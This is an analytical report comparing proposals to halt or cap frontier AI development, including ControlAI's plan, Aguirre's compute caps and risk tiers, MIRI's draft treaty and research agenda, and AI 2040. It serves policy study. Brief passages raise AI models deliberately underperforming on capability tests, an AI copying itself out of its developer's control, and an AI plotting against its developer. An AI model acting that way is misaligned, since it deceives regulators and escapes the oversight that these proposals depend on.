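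GUARD also provides the main reward for joining, access to its discoveries. The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on receiving any, since a discovery that helps chemists make medicines may also help someone make a weapon. Miotti accepted that GUARD might have to release some results only to governments. The most valuable discoveries may well be the ones GUARD is least willing to share, so a government deciding whether to join could reasonably give less weight to the promise of access.

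Phase 1 would also restrict "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Miotti argues, much as Scher and colleagues do, that people who fear surveillance should support this, because policing dangerous AI in every home would mean watching everyone. The argument depends on states being able to enforce the rules within their own borders, and critics of the plan doubt that China's regulators would be independent enough to do so.

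### Measuring intelligence and designing for safety

Metrology is the science of measurement. Miotti compares the study of intelligence today with the study of heat before thermometers, when people could feel that one thing was hotter than another but could not measure the difference. Common AI benchmarks are of limited use because they mainly rank models against one another and developers soon learn to beat them. Miotti would start with real-world comparisons, such as whether an AI can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Scientists would then try to use many such measurements to build a theory that predicts, before a system is trained, what it will be able to do. Regulators could use that theory to work out where superintelligence begins and set the legal limit safely below it, as engineers set a bridge's load limit below the weight it can bear.

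Docker was sceptical, noting that engineers had built steam engines well before anyone had a good theory of them. Miotti replied that nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone, and that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. This is a good reason to want a theory first, but it does not show that one is achievable. Intelligence may also be less like temperature than Miotti hopes. A single number can describe how hot an object is, but it would hide the fact that an AI can be far better than people at chess and worse at planning a holiday.

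The engineering half of Phase 2 aims to make AI "safe by design". Developers would write a precise specification of what a system may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. Programmers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, though it is slow and expensive. Miotti does not expect a complete proof for a general AI at first. Researchers might begin by proving that certain components behave correctly, or that a system cannot do great harm as long as it has limited computing power and no internet connection. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was funding work on a specification language for AI in 2024.

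The result would be what *A Narrow Path* calls transformative AI, which could automate most kinds of work but would remain a tool. People could still misuse it, and Miotti acknowledges that whoever controlled it would have enormous economic and military power.

### Laws that need the science first

Each phase depends on research that somebody would have to complete beforehand.

| Phase | What must already work | How far it had got |
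|---|---|---|
| 0: Safety | Tests of general intelligence; safety cases for general models; tests for escape | Miotti said in 2024 that no proper measure of intelligence existed |
| 1: Stability | Ways to count chips across borders; chips that can verify their own use; proof that GUARD's results are safe to share | Inspectors could visit data centres at once; remote checking of chips was still at an early stage in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues |
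| 2: Flourishing | Methods of formal proof that could extend to large trained models | Programmers had verified some conventional software |

The most serious difficulty is in Phase 0. Its regulator must decide whether a model surpasses human intelligence and whether a safety case is sound, but the plan leaves the science needed for both decisions to Phase 2.

*A Narrow Path* argues that governments can manage with cruder tools until better ones exist. Miotti calls compute "a very good proxy" for intelligence, and regulators can measure it now. Where regulators cannot measure what matters, the plan has them forbid more than may be necessary, so a model without a safety case would be illegal even if it were harmless. As a further precaution, a model that outperformed remote workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. Miotti also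 wants governments to start developing better tests immediately.

This answer works for safety cases because a regulator can refuse to license a system it does not understand. But people who would have benefited from that system then lose out.

The test works less well for the ban on superintelligence. Nobody can compare a model with remote workers until the model exists, so the test might detect a dangerous system only after its developer had built it. The test leaves a margin, because doing a remote worker's job is easier than outperforming all of humanity, but nobody could say how wide the margin was without the theory Phase 2 is supposed to supply. It might be narrow, since Miotti expects AI that matches people at AI research to lead very quickly to more powerful AI. A capable model might also do badly on the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

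In a 2025 policy hackathon entry that appears in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T concluded that the plan's rules on capabilities were technically unsound. Giftson T proposed a moratorium on all development of general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but warned that even this would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. Under this moratorium, regulators would not have to judge how intelligent each new model was, but they would have to stop companies from developing even the general models that ControlAI would license.

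## Keep the Future Human: hard compute caps and tiers of risk

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, proposes that governments cap the computation that goes into any AI system, which regulators can already count. Governments would judge systems by their abilities only below the cap. ControlAI's regulator, by contrast, would have to judge how intelligent a model is before anyone knows how to measure intelligence.

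Aguirre calls the thresholds of AGI and superintelligence "gates", and wants governments to keep them closed until people know how to control the systems beyond them. In a 2025 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he compared a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company might look after the fern, but the fern would have no say in it. On this view, a country that built superintelligence first would lose power as a result.

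Companies would instead build "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives the example of AlphaFold, which outperforms people at its one task. Its developers used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so the cap would not affect it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's appendixes define the three properties of an AGI more exactly. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means it can do many kinds of task, including some its developers never trained it for. Strong intelligence means it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

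Aguirre thinks that a system lacking any one of these properties is manageable. A brilliant but passive system can only give advice, which a person must act on. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. People can supervise an assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable, because they understand its work better than it does. Such systems can still do harm, but Aguirre prefers them to systems with all three properties.

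The three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre admits that pushing one very far tends to increase the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Developers could deliberately weaken a model's ability to plan, or build an "oracle" that avoids questions about what to do. Either would make the product less useful, so a company would need a reason to do it.

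### Four measures and two caps

The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes four measures to supply that reason.

The first measure in "Keep the Future Human" is compute accounting. Developers would report the computation used for every model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s). At first they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation used to produce it.

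The second is a pair of hard caps, 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s while running. Aguirre also caps the running speed because newer models give much better answers when they have more computation to think with. The total cap covers all the computation behind an output, including the computation used to produce it. A system running at the maximum speed on a single problem would therefore reach the total cap in less than four months.

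Third, developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability for harm, with safe harbors for less dangerous designs. The fourth measure is licensing, with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

The caps are much looser than those Aguirre first had in mind. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* used 10^25 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for running as illustrations. In under a year and a half, the training limit rose a hundredfold and the running limit ten-thousandfold. Aguirre said in the podcast that the cap should be at about the level companies can already reach, or a little higher. This makes it easier to accept, since nobody has to withdraw a product, but the longer governments wait, the higher the cap is likely to be.

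### The five tiers

The licensing scheme in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* has five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. Aguirre identifies the properties of several well-known systems, which is enough to assign some of them to tiers. The examples for RT-0 and RT-3 fit the definitions but are not Aguirre's.

| Tier | Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | A simple voice assistant | Nothing | Nothing |
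| RT-1 | One | GPT-4 (general); AlphaFold (intelligent) | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| RT-2 | Two | OpenAI's o3 (general and intelligent) | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | An agent that does an expert engineer's job unsupervised | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case with a guaranteed limit on risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
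| RT-4 | Any system above either cap | A model trained with over 50 times GPT-4's compute | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The tiers do not cover every danger. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses might be as narrow and passive as AlphaFold, but Aguirre would still move it to a higher tier because of what people could do with it.

The line between RT-2 and RT-3 matters most. A model counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it so, and programmers routinely turn chatbots into agents by giving them tools and running them in a loop. On a strict reading, o3 may already belong in RT-3. The leading models of late 2026, which companies sell as agents, almost certainly do. Their developers would then have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, which none of them can yet do. The tiers could therefore keep today's best models off the market, even though the caps allow larger ones.

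Aguirre is inconsistent about when developers must provide this guarantee. The main text requires it before development in the top tiers, while the appendix requires only an approved plan before training and does not require the guarantee until release. The difference matters because Aguirre also warns that building a system first and then deciding whether it is unsafe is "a dangerous road". A finished model can leak or be stolen, and a company that has spent heavily on one will want to use it.

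### Counting the computation behind an answer

A cap on training compute is easy to evade if developers count only the final training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent" model. The student can gain much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computation.

Aguirre's accounting rule is meant to prevent this. It counts every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, including the computation used to answer the question, train the model and prepare the data. If another AI wrote some of that data, the computation behind that AI counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Models that a person tried and rejected do not count.

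Suppose a company wants a small model for hospitals. A developer has a model the size of GPT-4 write a private set of training texts, and trains the small model on them. The company then fine-tunes the small model on medical questions. Aguirre would count the compute used to train the large model, generate the texts, train the small model, and fine-tune it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave out the compute used to train the large model.

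| Step | FLOP | Aguirre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Does not count |
| Writing the texts | 1 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Training the student | 3 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| **Total** | | **2.41 × 10^25** | **4.1 × 10^24** |

By Aguirre's count, the hospital model is well over the reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though the student and its fine-tuning took less than a third of that. By the Commission's count, it is under the same threshold in the EU's AI Act. The hospital company would also be exempt from the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that those duties apply to a company modifying someone else's model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

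In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving out the parent model's compute. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. Its developers made it partly by distilling the stronger DeepSeek-R1, whose training the figure leaves out. They say an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines counted parent models, so the EU considered a rule like Aguirre's and then dropped it.

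Whether fine-tuning should count toward compute thresholds is also disputed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the 2023 US executive order did not specify whether it counted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for excluding it because it used little compute compared with pretraining and because many different companies might fine-tune the same model. The first reason has weakened since developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

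Aguirre's rule closes the loophole but is hard to apply. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI, and a developer who trains on it cannot know which models wrote it or how much computation they took. The Commission leaves out publicly available AI-written data for roughly this reason. Casper and colleagues would exempt free, open resources unless the developer had recently released them itself. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then claim the exemption for it. Aguirre makes no such exemption. Someone would also have to decide how much a human editor must change a parent model's outputs before the parent's computation no longer counts, or a company could avoid the rule by hiring editors to make small changes.

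The rule also makes the cap tighter than it looks. If five successive models each take 10^26 FLOP to train, and each learns partly from the one before, the fifth model's total is at least 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half the cap, even though each training run used only a tenth of it.

### Closing the gates in four steps

Aguirre sketches how governments could bring the caps into force. First, the US executive branch would cite national security and ask companies not to start any training run above 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to American companies, foreign ones that do business in the United States, and anyone using American-made chips.

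Within about a year, US regulators would require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and would set rules for chipmakers. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", called the "custodian" in the 2023 essay, to keep computing. The governor would normally be the company that sold the chips, though several parties could share the job. It would see how much computation the chips were doing but have no direct access to the data or the model.

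In the third step, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would impose the US chip rules or stricter ones on their own manufacturers. They would restrict exports of the best chips to countries that stayed out, and give technical help to those that joined.

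Finally, the chips would report directly to the international agency as well as to the governor. The agency and its members would agree on limits, which would become law in each member country. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

In this sequence, the US government only asks companies to respect the cap until the last step, when it becomes binding. The 2023 essay predicted that most would comply, even if they complained, but none of the leading labs paused when the Future of Life Institute asked them to that year. Companies would be more likely to comply with a request from the White House, particularly because the limit is about ten times the compute of a typical frontier model. Countries could also write the cap into national law earlier, as Aguirre recommends elsewhere in the essay.

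### More or less political will than A Narrow Path

Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* in a footnote, but thinks it would take "even more political will and coordination". He says ControlAI's plan would send all frontier development through one international body and rely on outright prohibitions, whereas *Keep the Future Human* uses graduated restrictions.

A firm that planned to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would face different rules under the two plans. Under ControlAI's, it would need a licence and a safety case before it started, and the model could not surpass human intelligence. Under Aguirre's, it would have to register the run, but if the model was strong in only two properties, it would not need a safety case until release. Aguirre's plan would even let the firm sell a model that beat human experts if it could guarantee that the model was safe. However, ControlAI's brief to lawmakers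 sets no upper limit on compute, so Aguirre's plan would stop a very large training run that ControlAI's regulator might approve.

ControlAI also includes AI that improves AI among its main prohibitions. Aguirre mentions self-improving systems only in a footnote, as one of several kinds of AI it would be wise to forbid.

Aguirre's first two steps look easier to pass because they rely partly on powers governments already have and at first affect only a few companies. The last two need an agreement between the United States and China, as ControlAI's Phase 1 does. Aguirre's campaign website calls all four measures politically feasible, but the essay notes that most AI companies opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Aguirre considers quite mild. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

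### What each step needs from researchers

The US could announce the pause without any new research, because developers can already estimate whether a run will come near 10^27 FLOP. Registration needs an agreed way of counting compute. Aguirre wants the US standards agency, NIST, to write one first and international bodies to follow. Casper and colleagues supplied principles in 2025 and left the concrete standards to later work. The Commission's method accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. That may be accurate enough to decide who must file a form, but a company could exceed a hard cap by a wide margin and still claim its estimate was honest.

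The governor needs chips that can measure how much computation they perform and resist tampering. Aguirre thinks software updates to existing chips could meet many of the requirements, but that a robust system would need changes to later generations of chips.

The guarantees for RT-3 are the furthest from ready. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a number for how likely something is to happen, with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields publish such figures, for example the average time between failures of a part. They can do so because they have records of past failures or understand how the part works, whereas developers of a new AGI would have neither.

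Aguirre prefers to get around this with mathematical proof, as in ControlAI's Phase 2. Programmers might prove, for example, that a person can always shut a system down. In 2025 they could prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hoped that AI would help them prove more, and proposed a government programme on the scale of the Apollo project to develop the methods, along with secure chips and software. AI has since become much better at writing proofs. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody has one for "controllable" or "aligned with human values", both of which RT-3 requires.

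Aguirre sets a similar standard for allowing AGI. People would need guarantees "at the level of mathematical proof" that an AGI was controllable, or that it would be good for humanity by a definition they accepted. Aguirre would support even an AGI that nobody controlled if people understood the risks and chose it after a worldwide discussion. Researchers could prove that such a system met a definition of good, but the public would still have to agree on the definition.

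## MIRI's draft treaty and its research agenda for a halt

Aguirre would cap training at roughly the level companies can already reach. MIRI's Technical Governance Team would set the cap a thousand times lower, below the level of models people already use. MIRI, founded in 2000, worked mainly on alignment until it turned towards policy in 2023. The team published a research agenda in May 2025 and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that November.

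### Why the limits sit below today's frontier

MIRI's team would rather limit what an AI system can do than how much computation goes into it, but that would work only if someone could predict a model's abilities before training. MIRI's November 2025 post *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why nobody can do this yet. Scaling laws predict only a model's average error. Relating that error to performance on a real task such as AI research would require a benchmark that matches real work, which is very hard to design. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. A halt that froze them might eventually make good predictions possible.

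MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff that could be almost any distance away, and says the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". That is a good reason to stop early, but it does not settle whether to stop at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. The team thought the leading models of 2025, which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, were not yet dangerous in the way it feared.

The team chose a lower figure partly to allow for delay. It expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by one estimate the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP after two years might therefore match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The team also thought the leading models might be close to some dangerous abilities. Their developers had begun to say they could not rule out that the models would give novices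 substantial help with biological weapons.

A low limit on computation means losing whatever good the larger models would have done. It also makes cheating harder to spot, because a run of 10^24 FLOP might use 1,000 chips, while one of 10^26 would use 100,000. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run costs about a million dollars, so the ban would restrict many firms that have never been near the frontier. MIRI calls even this low limit a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much computation and the methods known when the agreement began.

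### What states would agree to

The draft has fifteen articles, and the training limits are in Article IV.

| Computation used in training | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | Up to a week | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A week to two years | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^23 FLOP on a model that predates the agreement | Over ten weeks | Prohibited |
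| Over 10^24 FLOP | Over two years | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

The draft treats any further training of an existing model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. It is too late to ban existing models, because in mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. States cannot recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

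The draft treaty would let anyone keep computing power equal to at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Someone breaking the treaty with one such cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI thinks somebody might notice a run that long. But the same cluster could break the limit on older models in under three months, and MIRI admits that governments probably cannot reliably find clusters of this size.

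Suppose a university wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 H100s about twelve days. It would have to train the model in a monitored facility and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an official list. The technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if its abilities looked worrying. They could also exempt some projects from the limits, such as medical tools, self-driving cars and safety tests. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information might leak through this access.

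The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so under the draft, if anyone exceeds the limits without permission, the other parties may presume that they are trying to build superintelligence. The coalition would not need to prove what a model could do or what its developer intended. ControlAI's regulator has no such presumption to rely on and must judge each model's intelligence.

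States would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary and register it. Owners would keep their chips and could continue running existing models. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. In April 2026 the team extended the definition of a cluster to cover memory as well as speed, with a limit of 1,280 GB. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the memory limit makes it harder to train a large model secretly across many small clusters.

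The agreement would also limit research, since better algorithms would otherwise make the caps less effective. MIRI's *Summary* lists the main targets: training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and methods that would bring general AI much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation it needs. Some of this work would continue under supervision and the rest would be illegal. Researchers could still develop narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis.

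### Two governments with a veto each

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. It would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which would inspect facilities and propose changes to the thresholds as algorithms improved. In an emergency the head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

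Requiring consensus makes the agreement easier for both governments to accept but harder to enforce against either. Under Article III, the council approves surprise inspections, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The council would also judge alleged violations, so an accused government would be one of two judges in its own case. *A Narrow Path* has the same weakness, because permanent members of its board have vetoes. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to monitor the other country, and their draft forbids interference with that work. If the council confirmed a violation, it could require closer monitoring or call for sanctions. Parties could use force as a last resort.

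Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to treaties like this one. It already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities, though it has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI hopes for a similar arrangement.

Any state could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, twice the period in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty. It would have to spend that year helping the others make sure it could not build superintelligence after leaving, and it would lose the right to own AI infrastructure. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Scher and colleagues also suggest two stronger deterrents, which the draft does not include. The United States and China could each install a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips, or they could keep key data centres in third countries.

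### How a halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. Their appendix on stages describes one route, which they call hypothetical.

The plan begins with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries start tracking chips and pay for early research on verification. They then set up secure lines between senior officials, warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving alignment and the social problems superintelligence would bring, and the sixth is for building superintelligence safely.

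The appendix gives no dates, which is a serious gap. MIRI argues for stopping soon because chips are spreading and algorithms are improving, but arms control usually takes years to get through stages like these. MIRI replies that a crisis or near miss can suddenly make possible a policy that had looked politically impossible. Governments might then skip stages, and they would need verification tools that already worked.

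Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions for lifting the halt: a proven science of alignment, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. A fundamental change to the agreement would need the consent of every council member, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. Either could also end it by leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

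### The treaty published with the book

The November draft has a close relative. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the book's website carries If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of the wording is identical, including the definition of superintelligence and the limit of sixteen H100s. (The book itself gives half that number as clearly safe.)

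The website's treaty differs mainly in who makes decisions. It sets up an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has a vote. The agency's council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by region, and it decides most matters by majority. A majority could order an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection. This would make the rules easier to enforce, but it would also give those two governments, whose signatures matter most, more reason to refuse to sign.

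If Anyone Builds It and the Technical Governance Team's research agenda also differ on smaller steps. The book does not recommend measures that merely keep open the option of a later shutdown, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand, while much of the agenda is about keeping that option open.

### Four futures, and a rating for each

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher distinguish the "Halt", a global stop to frontier AI that might last decades, from the "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and equipment that would let governments impose one. They accept that governments are not ready for a Halt, and ask them to preserve the ability to impose one later.

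MIRI's research agenda groups its questions under four possible futures. In Off Switch and Halt, countries together build the capacity to halt AI development and eventually use it. In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Light-Touch resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

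| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher based these ratings on their own judgement, and they seem to have assumed that the halt works. Two governments that signed an agreement and then suspected each other of cheating might face more than a low risk of war, particularly if the agreement allowed force. The table is more useful for showing what worries Barnett and Scher about each alternative. For example, they rate the National Project high on every risk except misuse, which they rate low because a government could keep its models away from terrorists.

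### The questions behind a halt

The agenda stars its most important questions, which, with their sub-questions, make up about 40% of the total. One concerns the detailed design of the off switch, which did not exist in May 2025. This includes whether an American president could stop AI development tomorrow, under what law, and which parts of the switch would take years to build. Somebody would also have to decide when to use it, knowing that a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision might be useless.

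**Trends in computing needs.** Governments want to monitor as few chips as they safely can, so they need to know how much computation a dangerous project takes and how fast that amount is falling. The amount depends partly on what counts as dangerous. If a little extra training can make a harmless model harmful, inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. Barnett and Scher also ask whether cutting researchers off from chips would slow the search for better algorithms or encourage it, and whether gaming chips could eventually replace data-centre chips.

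**Monitoring known chips.** Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Barnett and Scher want a basic method for places where inspectors have little access, perhaps based on power use or on limits to the connections between chips, and a better one for places where they can examine the code. They also want estimates of breakout time, such as how long North Korea would take to make its own equivalent of an H100.

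**Emergency response.** An AI might copy itself out of its developer's control, or a company might catch an AI plotting against it. The agenda covers who would shut such a system down and how, and whether a data centre can be switched off in more than one way. It also covers which "warning shots" would persuade which decision-makers, since evidence that alarms one person often doesn't alarm another. The authors worry that governments would survive an emergency, fix the immediate fault and carry on as before.

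In 2025, very little research existed on ways to halt AI development other than restricting compute. Governments could redirect skilled researchers, as the United States did after the Cold War by paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. They could also cut funding for research into more efficient training, or have developers train existing models not to help with that research.

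Barnett and Scher leave many questions about a long moratorium for later, when more people would be working on them, but some affect the design from the start. A halt has to outlast changes of government, unlike the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years. Central control of chips could help an authoritarian government, and countries that gave up building AI would expect a share of its benefits. Barnett and Scher also ask whether dismantling the chip industry would give the world more time to respond if someone cheated.

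The agenda came out six months before the draft agreement, so it does not assign its questions to the agreement's stages. Together, the two documents suggest roughly this order for them.

| Stage of the agreement | Questions to answer first |
|---|---|
| 1. Declarations and chip tracking | Where are the chips? What would persuade leaders to prepare an off switch? |
| 2. Secure lines and disclosures | Which training runs are large enough to report? What counts as an emergency, and who responds? |
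| 3. Negotiated limits and trial checks | How much computation is dangerous? How can inspectors recognise training? How long is breakout time? |
| 4. The agreement in force | How can inspectors check limits on research? What happens after a violation? |
| 5. Solving the problems of superintelligence | Which AI is safe to allow? How can the halt survive elections and avoid abuse? |
| 6. Building superintelligence | What evidence is enough to resume, and who may build? |

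Governments could begin the first two stages with rough answers, because a mistake would do them little harm. From the third stage onwards, rough answers would no longer be enough, because each country would be giving up something valuable while relying on its ability to check the other.

### What researchers have found since

The draft agreement is the team's most complete answer to the question about design. Others have started to compare it with competing proposals. *Is a pause enforceable?* introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, which examines eight proposals for an off switch or treaty. It raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which no one can police training runs.

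In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing model might be falling sixtyfold a year, not threefold. The treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP, and today's benchmark for the frontier is 10^26. Developers working within the limit would need about four years to match a 10^26 FLOP model at the slower rate, but only a little over one at the faster rate. If the faster estimate is right, the treaty would permit models as capable as today's best by about the start of 2028, unless its research restrictions slowed the fall in computing needs.

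Work on monitoring has gone furthest. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a July workshop describes software that can recognise training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data. Another paper, which won the workshop's best-paper award, showed that inspectors who know a data centre's exact set-up can rerun an AI's answers and get identical results, which would let them check that the data centre ran what its owner declared. Both are early demonstrations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification acknowledges that indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined cheat, and recommends research on secure chips.

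Governments may not have to wait for those chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes simpler measures that might take about a year to put in place. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find a way round them, which would give governments two years to develop something better. But the guess assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up research, and leading companies are working hard to build AI that does.

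*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a substantial answer to the neglected question about other levers. It describes 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Some are already used in other fields. Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Others are new, such as having an AI read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when it finds a probable violation. That would protect trade secrets, but the inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the AI or hidden code from it.

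Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more chips, which makes it easier to detect. Scher also expects most people to obey the law, and estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. This informal estimate assumes that people do the research. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but anyone with a capable AI model could run many copies of it.

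The remaining questions about a halt have received less attention. In August 2026 MIRI published a framework for predicting which warning shots would lead to an effective response, but writing an emergency plan is harder and is mainly a job for governments and AI companies. By September, the team's blog had no post devoted to how a moratorium could survive a change of government.

### Where the agenda could be wrong

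Barnett and Scher end with a list of assumptions that readers may reject. The most important is that a halt is politically and technically possible, and deserves more effort than making the alternatives safer. They also assume that alignment is hard, that AI could become catastrophically dangerous within years or decades, and that AI would go from human level to far beyond in less than ten years. They expect defences to fail often against new weapons, especially biological ones. They assume that the American and Chinese governments will come to treat AI as a major strategic matter, and that an American attempt at dominance could lead China to threaten war.

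The choice between halting and racing depends most on the assumption about alignment. If alignment is hard, it makes little difference which country builds superintelligence first, because neither could control it. If alignment is easy, the winner would gain enormous power, so both governments would have a strong reason to keep racing.

The off switch depends on fewer of these assumptions than the halt does. A government that thinks alignment is easy might still want the ability to stop a terrorist group's AI project or shut down an escaped system. Barnett and Scher hope to persuade such governments on those grounds. However, a switch able to stop a rival superpower needs inspectors in that country's data centres and a shared register of chips, which is much more than a government concerned only about terrorists would need.

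## The case for slowing, managing or deterring instead of prohibiting

MIRI's researchers think working toward a halt deserves more effort than making the alternatives safer. Many people who share their fear of superintelligence disagree. Some would let development continue slowly under international supervision, and others would rely on rival states to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. The Trump administration opposes both a pause and any new global authority over AI.

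### Superintelligence in 2040

The most detailed alternative is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. Their announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), describes it as a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They want to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over improving AI and progress becomes too fast for people to control.

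*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario that begins much as a ban would. Both countries declare their computing power, and the whole world stops training new models while they negotiate. Training then resumes under joint rules. Companies must publish their methods, but not their models' weights, which a secret project or a terrorist group could misuse. The two governments set a limit on models' capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.

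| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP, with few exemptions | Resume under a rising ceiling |
| Who develops | Small approved projects; later, a single global one | Existing companies, each regulated by its own country |
| Research into better methods | Restricted, and partly illegal | Public, and legal unless governments agree to ban it |
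| Safety research | Mostly on existing or smaller models | With AI as capable as top human experts |
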